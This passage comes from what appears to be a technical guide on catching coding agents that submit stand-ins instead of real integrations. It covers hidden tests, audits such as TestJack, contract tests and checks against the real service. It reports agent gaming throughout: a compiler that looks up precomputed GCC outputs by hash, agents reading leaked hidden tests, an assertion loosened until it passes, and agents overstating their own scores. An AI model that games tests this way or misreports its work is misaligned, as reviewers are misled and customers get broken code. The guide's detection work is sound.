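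2. The request gives the names and inputs of any functions the tests will call. Otherwise a correct change could fail because of a name.
3. The team stores the tests in a separate repository that only the merge server can read.
4. When the agent has finished, the server copies the change, runs the tests on the copy and deletes it.
5. The server reports which requirement failed, but not the input or the expected result.
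6. A reviewer reads the diff for inputs that the code seems to neglect and writes more tests, still taking the expected results from the request.

The last step uses the diff only to decide what to try, so that an invented price doesn't become an expected result.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows why the server should work on a copy. In one run of this benchmark, the hidden tests for each request stayed in the agent's workspace, where the agent could read them during the next request. For the two models with comparable results, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, pass rates were 4 to 5 points higher than in a run that graded a throwaway copy. The old tests protected existing behaviour, but they also revealed names and conventions that later hidden tests relied on.

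Tests meant to be hidden can remain readable in the agent's environment. Luo and colleagues describe a repair to a task in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from changes to real projects. The repair blocked access to the solution through the git history but left a readable copy of the withheld test elsewhere in the container image. The repair seemed to work because the original exploit failed when replayed, but one of seven fresh attempts found the copy. A team can check for such leaks by running an agent on a trial task and searching its log for the hidden tests.

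Error messages can also reveal the expected answers. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two agents improved a program on a collection of Quran recitations, and the failure report in the first study printed the expected answers. For the second study, the researchers removed those answers, fixed the split between visible and held-out recordings in advance, and scored the held-out recordings themselves.

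An agent can learn something about a hidden test even if it sees only that its code failed. After several rounds of corrections against the same hidden test, the test is no longer really held out, and the team should move it to the visible suite and write a new one.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) provides the most direct measurement of what visible tests miss. In each of the benchmark's 30 tasks, an agent has to build a complete program, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification, starter code made of stubs, and a set of visible tests.

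The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden ones combine features. For a SQL database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may use all three in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, and a reference program for each task passes both sets. In all, there are 1,779 visible tests and 2,783 hidden ones. The main measure is the difference in pass rates:

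gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Zhao and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.5, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3-Coder and MiniMax-M2.7. Each passed nearly all the visible tests but a smaller share of the hidden ones. The gap was larger for weaker models.

Gaps also grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21), so size is a poor predictor of the gap on any one task. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Most pull requests are much smaller than 10,000 lines, so the large gaps are a poor estimate for ordinary changes.

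The most extreme example is a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. OpenAI's Codex compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program by its hash, looked up the output and produced code that printed it, as version C of the shipping function does on a smaller scale. It passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones.

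The same run had earlier produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program directing the agent kept the lookup table instead, because it selected attempts by their score on the visible tests. Any team that keeps whichever of an agent's attempts passes the most visible tests runs the same risk.

An agent's SQL database passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and each piece worked alone. But a query that joined employees to departments and then grouped the results by a joined column failed, because the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from the join.

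Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce the gap by showing the agent more tests, including some that combine features, with mixed results. On the SQL task, the overall gap fell from 35 points to 9, though that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each one is worth about nine points. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. They suggest that extra tests help when the agent can do the work but the original tests don't require it to, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard for the agent.

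### Whether a gap shows gaming

Zhao and colleagues call the difference a "reward hacking gap", but they found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. They sorted the programs into genuine solutions, features that didn't work together, missed edge cases and deliberate exploits. They also say that the SQL database wasn't a deliberate hack.

On the same tests, Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passed 97.8% of the visible ones and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler failed to reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The test suite used to develop the compiler had checked only valid programs, so the compiler was incomplete, but it contained no faked logic.

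EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar problem in training experiments, where many apparent hacks were honest but buggy attempts that passed because the tests were weak. Hidden tests may not help much in detecting cheating either, since *EvilGenie* found only a minimal improvement from them.

A gap of zero can also mean that a program fails every test. Some of the C compilers in SpecBench had no gap because they didn't work at all. The hidden pass rate therefore matters more to a reviewer than the gap.

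Here too, the source of the result distinguishes substitution from ordinary defects. The compiler's lookup table is a substitution because it contains answers that GCC computed in advance. The SQL database computes its answers from the data but gets some wrong, so it has ordinary defects. Neither is ready to merge, but the database may need only repairs, while the lookup table has to be removed.

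### Results for newer models

Nobody appears to have published SpecBench results for the current models. The nearest evidence is from November, when *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 26 long engineering tasks. Where both visible and hidden cases could be scored, models scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden ones. Most gaps were between 10 and 22 points, but Gemini 4 Argon's was 35.

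These gaps aren't directly comparable with SpecBench's. Cole and colleagues scored qualities such as speed, cost and accuracy on a continuous scale instead of counting passed tests, and some of their hidden cases deliberately differed from the ones the agents had. Cheating seems to explain little of the difference, since only eight of 2,912 scores changed when the researchers gave zero to attempts in which a model had cheated successfully.

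The models also overestimated their scores on the hidden tests by an average of 21 points. Asking an agent whether its code will work on new cases is therefore a poor substitute for running the code on them.

The problem is less common in smaller tasks. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of solutions that passed every visible test failed a hidden one. In one set-up, DeepSeek-V4-Flash could revise 55 solutions after seeing the visible test results. All 55 had passed, so it changed none, but five failed the hidden tests. Letting an agent retry until its tests pass doesn't fix faults that those tests miss.

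### Tests written after the change

TestJack, the auditing system from Yao and colleagues, writes tests after the agent has finished. It tries to prove that submissions that passed a coding benchmark's official tests are wrong. It checks its tests against the benchmark's reference solution, which is often the change that the project's developers merged.

An AI auditor first makes three copies of the repository, one with the submission, one with the reference solution and one with neither. It then works through these steps:

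1. Split the request into requirements that a test can check, and note which ones the official tests cover.
2. Look through the submission for code that the official tests never run, signs of gaming and ordinary defects.
3. For each suspected fault, write a test of the behaviour the request requires.
4. Keep the test only if the reference solution passes it and the submission fails it.

A second AI agent then compares each test with the request and rejects any test that checks for something the request doesn't require. The agent doesn't use the reference solution to decide what the request requires. TestJack counts a submission as refuted if it fails at least one of the remaining tests.

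An official test that passes on the copy with neither solution can't show whether the agent did the work. For example, if version B is already in the shop's code and the agent's task is to replace it with live rates, the 1 kg test passes before the agent changes anything. A team can find such tests by running the suite on the main branch without the agent's change.

Three of the auditor's checks directly target stand-ins. The auditor compares the literals in the code with those in the tests. To catch branches that handle exactly the tested inputs, it changes an input slightly and checks whether the result goes wrong, which would expose version C. To find stubs behind a few working functions, it lists every function, option and behaviour that the request names and tries each one.

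Version D would probably pass all three checks. It shares no literals with the tests, its price stays believable when the weight changes slightly, and the one function the request names exists and returns a sensible value. To catch it, the auditor would have to test whether the code uses "live rates".

### What TestJack found

Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing submissions from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.5 and 5.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. TestJack refuted 1,545 of them, or 34.4%. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose creators wrote its tasks and tests from scratch. DeepSWE accounts for 1,240 of the refutations, so the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks.

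A separate audit suggests that TestJack may be strict. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, human reviewers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks. On the same benchmark, TestJack refuted 219 passing submissions as incomplete. There were two submissions per task, so these came from at least 15% of tasks. Either OpenAI's reviewers missed some weak tests or TestJack sometimes required too much.

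The auditor gives each submission a verdict, such as "reward hack" or "incorrect despite passing", but Yao and colleagues don't publish how many submissions received each verdict, so the share of refutations that were substitutions is unknown. Two cases they describe in detail show both kinds of fault.

In the first case, an agent had to make the music server Navidrome store the image files for each album. Its code used a database column that it never created. The submission passed because the only official test checked that a folder scan found `cover.jpg`. The code was unfinished rather than a placeholder. Some of the project's older tests fail on the submission, but the benchmark didn't run them, so a team that runs its full suite would have caught the fault.

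The second is closer to substitution. An agent working on the book catalogue Open Library had to move readers' notes from one work to another and report how many notes it couldn't move because of a conflict. The official test contained one conflict, and the agent's code reported 1 no matter how many there were. A test with two conflicts exposed the error. Yao and colleagues don't claim this was deliberate, because the request described a conflict as recording "one failure".

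Such an audit is affordable for important changes. Based on the published costs, a full audit comes to about $9 per submission on the three benchmarks where Yao and colleagues compared methods.

### Tests fixed in advance

Reading the submission makes a large difference to what the tests find. SWE-ABS, an earlier system, strengthens a benchmark's tests before anyone has submitted a solution. It looks for code in the reference solution that the tests don't reach, and adds tests that reject deliberately faulty variants of that solution. On the three benchmarks, Yao and colleagues compared it with their full audit:

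| Method | When it writes the tests | Share of the full audit's refutations it recovered |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-ABS | Before any submission | 9.9% |
| TestJack, from the task alone | Before any submission | 13.4% |
| TestJack, cheaper version | Before any submission, then after auditing up to three per task | 72.4% |

The cheaper version runs each new test on all the other submissions for the same task, which a team with a single pull request can't do. The comparison also favours TestJack because it uses TestJack's own full audit as the standard instead of human judgements. That audit confirmed only about half of the refutations by SWE-ABS or the cheaper version.

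Tests written before reading the submitted code can miss errors. In one task, which asked for a new way to store cookies in the Python library httpx, 42 submissions passed the official tests. Of these, 11 failed further tests written from the task alone. The auditor then read three of the remaining submissions and wrote four more tests, which another 13 failed. One submission copied cookies from an existing store but lost the setting that restricts them to encrypted connections. The official tests had checked copying and the encryption setting separately, but not together.

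A hidden suite written in advance therefore tests the main claims in a request well but is poor at catching mistakes peculiar to one implementation. Version D breaks a main claim, so a test written in advance is enough to catch it. A stand-in buried in one branch of a large change may show up only when someone reads the code and tests that branch.

### When no reference solution exists

TestJack's method depends on a reference solution, which a new feature in daily work doesn't have. Without one, when a new test fails, the mistake could be in the code or in the test.

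Wrong tests are common even in widely used benchmarks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because the hidden tests require details that the request leaves out or contradicts. In one task, the request showed one space at the start of each line of a table of contents but the hidden tests required two, so an agent that followed the request exactly would have failed.

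A reference solution doesn't always show what the request required, either. In a task for Textual, a Python library for text-based interfaces, all 30 submissions failed one of TestJack's new tests. The request never fully defined what a flag meant, and the test required the meaning used in the reference solution. TestJack attributes such a failure to the request if the request doesn't state the requirement and more than half of the models don't meet it. A team could apply this rule by having several models attempt the same task, although the models may all misread the request in the same way.

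The instructions for TestJack's auditor list three substitutes for a missing reference: an explicit clause in the request, the established behaviour of the original software, and a minimal independent implementation. For the shipping function, the output of the carrier's price calculator can serve as the established behaviour.

| Substitute | Test of version D | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
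| A clause in the request | Make the carrier's double return 12.35 for 3 kg to postcode 20095 and require that quote | Fails, because version D returns 8.59 | Needs a precise clause |
| Established behaviour | Compare the quote for 20 kg to Munich with the carrier's own price calculator | Fails unless the calculator also gives 28.99 | Prices can match by luck, and the expected price goes out of date |
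| An independent implementation | Have someone who hasn't seen the diff write the function, then run both with the same double | Fails if the second version calls the carrier | The second author may also invent prices |

The clause works best here because the tester can see from "live rates" where the price must come from. The tester doesn't need to know what delivery to Hamburg costs, and the test stays valid when the carrier changes its prices.

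The price calculator is more useful when the request names no source but the right answer exists somewhere. Checking a price by hand takes only a minute, and trying several parcels of different weights makes a lucky match less likely. Writing an independent version is worth the effort mainly for calculations, where two people can reach the same answer in different ways. A second agent writing that version should start in a new session with only the request.

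None of these substitutes helps if the request is vague. If the shop had asked only to "show shipping costs", the test with 12.35 would have no basis, and version D might be what the shop wanted. When a test fails and its expected result is in doubt, the reviewer should ask the person who made the request before sending the failure to the agent. Otherwise the agent may change correct code to satisfy a wrong test, for example by adding a second space that nobody asked for.

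## Contract and end-to-end tests of claimed integrations

The held-out test that requires a quote of 12.35 exposes version D of the shipping function, but it still replaces the carrier with a test double. The genuine version G could pass it and still fail on the first real order, for example because the carrier's address is wrong. Checking whether the shop can get a live price requires a test that connects to the carrier.

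### What a mocked test leaves out

A test double for `shipping.carrier` replaces everything beyond the call to `get_rate`: the address, the key, the format of the request, the network and the parsing of the reply. Any of these could be wrong or missing without changing the test result. If an agent wrote both the function and its test, the test only checks the code against the agent's own assumptions about the carrier.

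Tests that use a mock can pass even when the code calls a method that doesn't exist. Suppose the carrier's library has a method called `fetch_rate`, and the agent misremembers it as `get_rate`. By default, Python's `patch` creates a double that accepts any method name, so both shipping tests pass and the first customer gets an error. With `@patch("shipping.carrier", autospec=True)`, the double has only the methods of the real object, and the tests fail. The extra argument is worth requiring, but it checks only names and arguments, so a client that sends its requests to a nonexistent address would still pass.

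A passing mocked test can therefore show that the shop's code would handle a carrier's response correctly, but it is no evidence that the shop can get a response from the carrier.

### How often agents add mocks to tests

Hora and Robbes studied 1,254,878 commits made in 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Their tables show that 36% of agents' commits that add or change tests also add doubles (3,934 of 11,035), against 26% for other authors. In the abstract, they describe the 36% as a share of all commits by agents, but that share works out at 8.1%, against 3.4% for everyone else.

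Part of the gap reflects which projects use agents. In repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added test doubles was 36% for agents and 28% for other authors. In repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, respectively, a difference that Hora and Robbes call negligible.

The study identified test doubles by searching for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", which was correct for 94 of the 100 commits checked by hand. This method doesn't show whether a test needed its double, so the study shows that agents mock more, but not necessarily that they mock too much. The study also covers only test files, so it misses fake clients in production code.

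Written instructions against mocks may help a little. The browser-use project's instruction file for agents forbids mocks in tests except for the language model. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits there that added mocks, two of which didn't seem to fit the exception. Few projects give such instructions. Of about 112,000 Claude Code instruction files on GitHub, 102,000 mentioned tests but only 13,000 mentioned mocks.

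### Mocks that run but check too little

Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, tested how well models write the mocking parts of a test. Their benchmark, MockBench, has 165 tasks from real Java and Python projects. In each task, a model or agent has to write the parts that were removed from a working test suite: the mock objects, their preset responses, and the assertions about how the code called the mocks.

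They tried six models on their own and three coding agents, all of which ran on DeepSeek-v4-pro. The clearest comparison is between that model alone and the same model inside an agent:

| Measure | Java, model alone | Java, three agents | Python, model alone | Python, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that ran and passed | 44.1% | 71.2% to 88.7% | 86.5% | 79.2% to 96.0% |
| Original call assertions reproduced | 61.2% | 45.7% to 59.8% | 71.8% | 36.6% to 46.5% |
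| Planted faults caught | 68.9% | 60.0% to 70.7% | 97.5% | 69.9% to 89.8% |

The researchers planted faults by duplicating, dropping, reordering or adding calls, or by giving a call a wrong argument. They kept only the faults that the original suite caught through its assertions about calls.

The agents got far more Java tests to run, but their mocks were no more faithful to the originals and caught no more faults overall. Selection may explain this, since Ning and colleagues scored faithfulness only on suites that ran, and the agents' extra suites may have been harder. That explanation is weaker for Python, where the model alone already passed most tests. The assertion score is also strict, counting a different but equally good assertion as a miss. The planted faults are better evidence because any assertion that catches the fault counts.

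Repairing a test can weaken it, as happened in Zipkin, a tool for tracing requests through a system. The original test required exactly two calls to a method. Claude Code wrote an assertion that required one, and the test failed. Claude Code then changed the assertion to "at least once", which passed but could no longer detect extra calls.

The same kind of repair could let version D through. If a test requires a call to `get_rate` and the function makes none, deleting that requirement makes the test pass. Reviewers should question any commit that loosens or removes an assertion about a call. Giving the agent more time doesn't solve this. When Ning and colleagues doubled the time limit from five minutes to ten, more tests ran, but the mocks were no more faithful.

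### Contract tests step by step

A contract test checks that a double behaves like the service it replaces. As Pact's *Introduction* explains, a common way to do this is to check that every call to the double returns what the real application would return. Pact is an open-source tool for such tests. In its terms, the program that needs the data is the consumer, and the program that supplies it is the provider. Suppose for now that the carrier's developers also use Pact. According to Pact, the consumer's half comes first:

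1. The shop's developer describes one request, such as the rate for 3 kg to postcode 20095, and the least that the reply must contain, such as a number called `price`.
2. Pact starts a mock provider, and the shop's client sends it a real web request.
3. The mock provider compares this request with the description. If they match, it sends the described reply, and the test checks that the client reads the price correctly.
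4. Once every described request has passed, Pact writes them all to a file, which is the contract.

The carrier then has to show that its real service keeps to the contract:

5. The shop's build server publishes the contract to the Pact Broker, a server that both teams use. A changed contract can automatically start a build at the carrier.
6. During that build, Pact sends each request to the carrier's real code and checks that the reply contains at least what the contract requires. The carrier's developers can first load the data it needs, such as a tariff for that postcode.
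7. The carrier's build server publishes the result. Before a release, the command described in Pact's *Can I Deploy* looks up whether the shop's new version has passed with the version of the carrier's service now in production.

The contract test is much stronger than an ordinary mocked test because the carrier also checks its side of the contract. If the carrier renames `price` to `total`, its build fails, whereas a mock in the shop's tests would keep returning `price`.

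The contract file has to come from a test that ran. Pact's *FAQ* compares writing it by hand, or generating it from a specification, to marking your own exam. If an agent adds a contract file to a pull request, the reviewer should delete it and check that the shop's tests generate the same file.

### Why a verified contract doesn't clear version D

Pact's *Writing Consumer tests* recommends testing only the class that makes the web requests and as little other code as possible. In the shop, that class is `HttpCarrier`. An agent could deliver the formula in version D together with a working `HttpCarrier`. The contract test would pass and the carrier would verify the contract, but no customer would get a price from the carrier.

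*Pact Testing*, a guide for developers of the British government's website, includes a real contract of this kind between a service called Places Manager and GDS API Adapters, a shared library of client code. Verifying the contract shows that the library and the service are compatible, but not that any particular page uses the library.

An old verification can also hide a later substitution. According to Pact's *Provider verification results*, a contract that hasn't changed since its last verification counts as verified, so the consumer can usually be released right after its own tests pass. Suppose the team merges version G with its contract, and six months later an agent replaces the call with the formula but leaves the client and its test unchanged. The contract stays the same, so the release check still passes.

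Adding one test that calls `quote_shipping` instead of the client, with the carrier's address set to that of the mock provider, closes most of this gap. After the test, Pact checks that the expected request arrived, so versions A to D fail. Version E passes because the mock provider always answers, and version F passes if the test sets a key. Pact advises caution with tests that cover several layers of a program, because they break easily and multiply the requests that the provider has to verify. That is a good reason to limit such tests to one for each claimed integration, but not to omit them entirely.

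Contracts also do little to check that both sides interpret a request the same way. In an example from Pact, a program sends `lastname` to a service that expects an optional `surname`, and the service ignores the unknown field and reports success. Similarly, a carrier might ignore a misnamed postcode field and return a price for its default zone, and the contract would still hold. Requiring the reply to repeat the postcode would expose the mistake.

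The biggest obstacle for the shop is that the carrier has to take part. Pact lists public services, and providers whose developers don't use the tool, as poor fits. Most parcel carriers are probably both. The Code Whisperer's *Getting Started with Contract Tests* describes a method that needs no tool. For every answer a double gives, somebody writes a test showing when the real service gives that answer. The shop would need at least one test for a normal price and one for each error its doubles imitate, such as a rejected postcode. These tests have to call the carrier's service.

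### Four checks on the real connection

An end-to-end check runs the whole path from `quote_shipping` to the carrier and back. Many services offer a sandbox for this, a separate copy with its own keys where requests have no real consequences.

The simplest check is to get the sandbox's price for a 20 kg parcel to Munich and compare it with the shop's quote. Version D fails unless its price happens to match, as with the carrier's price calculator.

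Changing the price at the carrier rules out such luck. If the sandbox lets customers set their own tariff, the reviewer can raise it by 1.00, clear any recent quotes the shop has stored, and ask for the quote again. Version G's quote rises by 1.00, while version D's stays at 28.99. This check serves the same purpose as the property-based test with a random carrier price, but it leaves all of the shop's own code in place, including the code that chooses the client.

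The reviewer can also put an identifier in the request and look for it in the carrier's log. `quote_shipping` has no parameter for one, but an unusual weight such as 7.313 kg can serve instead. The log must belong to the carrier, or to a network proxy that the team controls, because code in the shop can write "requested rate from carrier" to its own log without sending anything. Finding the identifier proves that the request arrived, but a function that calls the carrier, ignores the answer and returns a price from its own formula would also pass.

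The last check needs no sandbox. The reviewer cuts off the network and requires an error:

```sh
docker run --rm --network none -e CARRIER_KEY=dummy shop \
  python -c 'from shop.shipping import quote_shipping
print(quote_shipping(20, "80331"))'
```

This command starts the shop's container image with no network connection. The shop can't fetch a live price, so any price it prints comes from another source. Version D prints 28.99 and version E prints 9.99. Version F raises an error, as the genuine version does, because the dummy key selects the real client. Removing `-e CARRIER_KEY=dummy` repeats the earlier check without a key, which exposes version F.

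| Check | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the sandbox's price, key set | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Change the price at the carrier, key set | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Find the identifier in the carrier's log, key set | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Block the network, key set | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Block the network, no key | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

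The test in the last row is not enough on its own, because version D would pass it if a key check were added. A function that contacts the carrier but discards the answer passes both blocked-network checks, since it also fails without a network, but changing the price exposes it. A sensible minimum is therefore to change the price at the carrier and block the network both with and without a key.

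The choice of parcel also matters, because a function may contact the carrier only for heavy ones. Reviewers should test with ordinary inputs, and add others if the diff contains branches.

### Silent fallbacks

Version E passes most of these checks because it works whenever the carrier does:

```python
def quote_shipping(weight_kg, postcode):
    try:
        return carrier.get_rate(weight_kg, postcode)
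    except Exception:
        return 9.99
```

Blocking the network triggers only one kind of failure. In a container with no connection, the client fails immediately because it can't look up the carrier's address. A handler that caught only timeouts wouldn't catch that error, so the check would pass. Several other failures are worth testing separately: no reply for a minute, a rejected key, a server error, and a reply without a price. In each case, the customer should see that no quote is available.

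Some shops do want a fallback, because losing an order can cost more than misquoting one. The request should then say so, and the code should make the substitution visible:

```python
    except CarrierUnavailable:
        log.warning("carrier unavailable, quoting the flat rate")
        return Quote(FLAT_RATE, source="flat rate")
```

The checkout page can now label the price as an estimate, and the team can count the warnings. An expired key or a programming mistake still causes an error, as long as the client raises `CarrierUnavailable` only when the carrier is down. The test should require a quote marked "flat rate" when the network is blocked.

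No check before the merge can detect a key that expires three months later. Pact's *FAQ* suggests finding functions that have stopped working in production with synthetic transactions, scheduled requests that imitate a customer. The shop could request the same quote every hour through its own website and directly from the carrier, using separate keys. If the shop's key had expired, version E would return 9.99 while the carrier returned the real price.

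### Recorded responses

Some test tools save a service's replies to a file the first time the tests run and replay them after that. Later runs are fast and need no API key. A recorded reply is also better evidence of how the service responds than an invented one, because the service did once send it.

That first run requires the real service, which is often unavailable. Ning and colleagues cite research by Spadini and colleagues in which 83% of tests with mocks used them because the real dependency was unavailable, unreliable or hard to set up.

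Recordings also go stale. If the carrier renames a field, tests that replay the old recordings keep passing while every live quote fails. The team can make new recordings each week and compare them with the old ones. New prices are normal, but a new or missing field means somebody should check the client.

An agent can fit a formula to a recorded price just as it can to an expected price in a test. It can also write the recording without calling the carrier, since a recording is usually a plain text file. The merge server should therefore make its own recording before anyone treats the file as evidence that the carrier replied.

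Requests saved in recordings or contracts may include keys, so tools can remove the keys before saving. Pact's *FAQ* says a saved access token has probably expired by the time the provider's build uses it. One workaround is to insert a valid token just before sending the request, but the *FAQ* warns that altering the request makes it easier to miss an important part of the interaction. In the shop's case, the test could then pass even if the client sent no key.

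### When the sandbox misleads

A sandbox may run an older version of the service, accept requests that the live service rejects, or return one fixed price for every parcel. If that price were 9.99, versions A and B would pass the price comparison. Before using a sandbox, the reviewer should request prices for two different parcels directly from it and check that they differ.

The team can also test a shipping quote with one request to the live service, since requesting a quote doesn't create a shipment. A live test of a payment or booking has real effects, so it would need a small amount and a way to cancel.

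### Cost and false alarms

Microsoft (2025) rates contract tests as simple and fast with medium coverage, and integration tests as complex and slow with high coverage. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they explain why teams prefer to have few end-to-end tests. Pact's *FAQ* gives the example of a ten-hour test suite, which may feel reassuring but delays the fix when a bug turns up. Pact's *Question archive* explains that end-to-end tests also cover so much that it is hard to tell what went wrong.

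These objections apply less to a few checks for substitution. The team can limit these checks to pull requests that claim a new integration or change an existing one. If the quote doesn't change when the carrier's price does, the reviewer also knows to start with the line that returns the price.

Tests over a network are sometimes flaky, meaning they occasionally fail even though the code is fine. If each of ten checks fails this way in 1% of runs, at least one will fail in about 9.6% of pull requests (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Allowing each check three attempts cuts this to about one in 100,000 pull requests, as long as the failures are independent, which they aren't if the sandbox is down for an hour.

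Retrying can hide a real fault that appears only occasionally. It is much safer in a check for substitution, because version D ignores the carrier's price on every attempt. The blocked-network check needs no retry because it doesn't depend on the sandbox.

Little is known about how many missing integrations these checks find in practice. Hora and Robbes counted test doubles in commits, and Ning and colleagues ran their agents in containers without network access, so neither study shows how the code behaved with a real service. A team that adopts the checks should record whether each failure came from a stand-in, an ordinary bug or the sandbox.

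### Keys in automated checks

A check against the sandbox needs a key, which the merge server gives to code that nobody has approved yet. That code could print the key in a log or send it elsewhere, so a person should review the diff before the check runs. The team should never make live keys available to a pull request, and should instead use a key that works only in the sandbox and has a low request limit.

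Many test suites skip their integration tests when no key is set, so the merge page shows a green result although nothing contacted the carrier. With version F, the tests can pass even when they run, because without a key they get their prices from the fake. On the merge server, a missing key should therefore make the check fail. Teams that accept pull requests from outside contributors have to plan for this, since GitHub by default withholds keys from automated checks on code from another person's copy of the repository.

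### When no sandbox exists

Without a sandbox, the reviewer can still block the network, which exposes versions D and E, and F when no key is set. To see whether the price follows the carrier's reply, the reviewer can run a small imitation of the carrier:

```python
import json, random
from http.server import BaseHTTPRequestHandler, HTTPServer

class Carrier(BaseHTTPRequestHandler):
    def do_GET(self):
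        price = random.randint(100, 9999) / 100
        print(self.path, price)
        self.send_response(200)
        self.end_headers()
        self.wfile.write(json.dumps({"price": price}).encode())

HTTPServer(("localhost", 8080), Carrier).serve_forever()
```

The reviewer sets the client's address to `http://localhost:8080` and asks for a quote. The server prints the request it received and the random price it returned, and the shop's quote should match that price. Version D sends no request, so the server prints nothing. The reviewer can test for a fallback like the one in version E by changing the server's status code from 200 to 503 (service unavailable) and requiring an error.

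This server is a fake, but the agent didn't write it. It confirms that the shop sends a request and uses the reply, but not that the real carrier would accept the request, so the reviewer should compare the printed request with the carrier's published documentation.

Someone with a live account can then make one real request and attach the carrier's log entry to the pull request. If nobody has an account yet, the description should say that the code has never contacted the carrier. The team can keep the feature switched off until someone makes that request, then turn it on for a small share of customers and compare their quotes with the carrier's invoices.

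## Language models as reviewers of suspected substitutions

Held-out tests and checks against a real service take time to set up, so a team has to choose which changes get them. A language model can read every pull request and list the claims that the code doesn't appear to fulfill. Unlike a lint rule, it can compare the code with the meaning of "live rates" and flag the formula in version D. It can also misclassify the formula as an ordinary pricing rule and approve it.

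### What the reviewing model sees

A model can only find faults that are visible in the material it receives. For the shipping function, each addition makes another kind of stand-in detectable:

| Material | What the model could notice | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The diff alone | The fixed prices in A and B, the table in C, the error handler in E | Whether the shop wanted the formula in D |
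| The diff and the request | The missing call to the carrier in D | What an existing client does without a key |
| The whole repository | The fake client in F | Whether its reading of the code is right |
| Permission to run the code | The price each version returns without a network or a key | Whether the live carrier would accept the request |

A reviewing model can't catch changes to tests that it isn't shown. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), the judge saw the problem and the agent's final solution but none of the agent's commands, so it could not notice edited test files. Including the tests in the diff solves this.

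The agent's session log would also reveal tampering, but it contains the agent's justifications, which may mislead a reviewing model. Yao and colleagues instruct TestJack's auditor to use such a log only as supporting evidence.

For a large change, the team also has to decide which files the model reads. InfoQ's *Alibaba Open Sources OpenCodeReview for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports that Alibaba's tool uses fixed rules to select and group files before a model analyses them. Fixed rules make the selection repeatable, but a rule that skipped the carrier's client would hide version F from the model.

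### A question that demands evidence

"Is this code correct?" invites an opinion that nobody can check. A better question makes the model name the unmet claim, the line responsible and an input that exposes the fault:

```text
Read the request and the diff, including changes to tests.
List each behaviour the request asks for. For each one, give:
  claim     the exact words of the request
  line      the file and line that produce the result
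  verdict   fulfilled, not fulfilled, or cannot tell
For each claim that is not fulfilled, add:
  input     arguments, settings and outside replies that show the fault
  expected  the result the request requires
  actual    the result this code gives
Without such an input, the verdict is "cannot tell".
Ignore style, speed and anything the request does not ask for.
```

For version D, a good answer would quote "from the carrier's live rates" and point to `price = 4.99 + 1.20 * weight_kg`. The input could come from the held-out test, where the carrier returns 12.35 and version D returns 8.59. Anyone can check the answer by running the function on that input, and if it returns 12.35, the model was wrong. For version E the input would include a timeout, and for version F a missing key.

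The input matters because merely asking a model to explain its objections can make its reviews worse. Jin and Chen gave five models more than 700 short tasks in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. On the HumanEval tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions when it only had to answer yes or no. When it also had to explain any objection and write a fix, it rejected 73.2%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure rose from 26.2% to 36.0%, but both models also accepted slightly fewer faulty solutions.

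Nearly half of the reasons for rejecting correct code were broad claims of a logic error, often without a testable counterexample. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. The last line of the question format is meant to discourage this. Jin and Chen also propose running the original code and the model's fix on the same tests, rather than treating the fix as proof of an error.

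*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses a shorter format. The judge must name a mechanism, such as special treatment of test inputs, and cite the lines in one sentence. This suits the lookup table in version C better than the invented formula in version D, which fits none of the named mechanisms.

Specific findings also help the agent repairing the code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, one round of telling the agent which tests failed achieved about as much as three rounds of telling it only that verification had failed.

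### Judges on short contest problems

*EvilGenie* (May 2026 version) compares model judges with held-out tests, a check for edited test files, and human review. It uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. Agents worked in a folder where they could read and edit the test script and the visible test cases. The researchers held back 30% of the cases, up to ten per problem.

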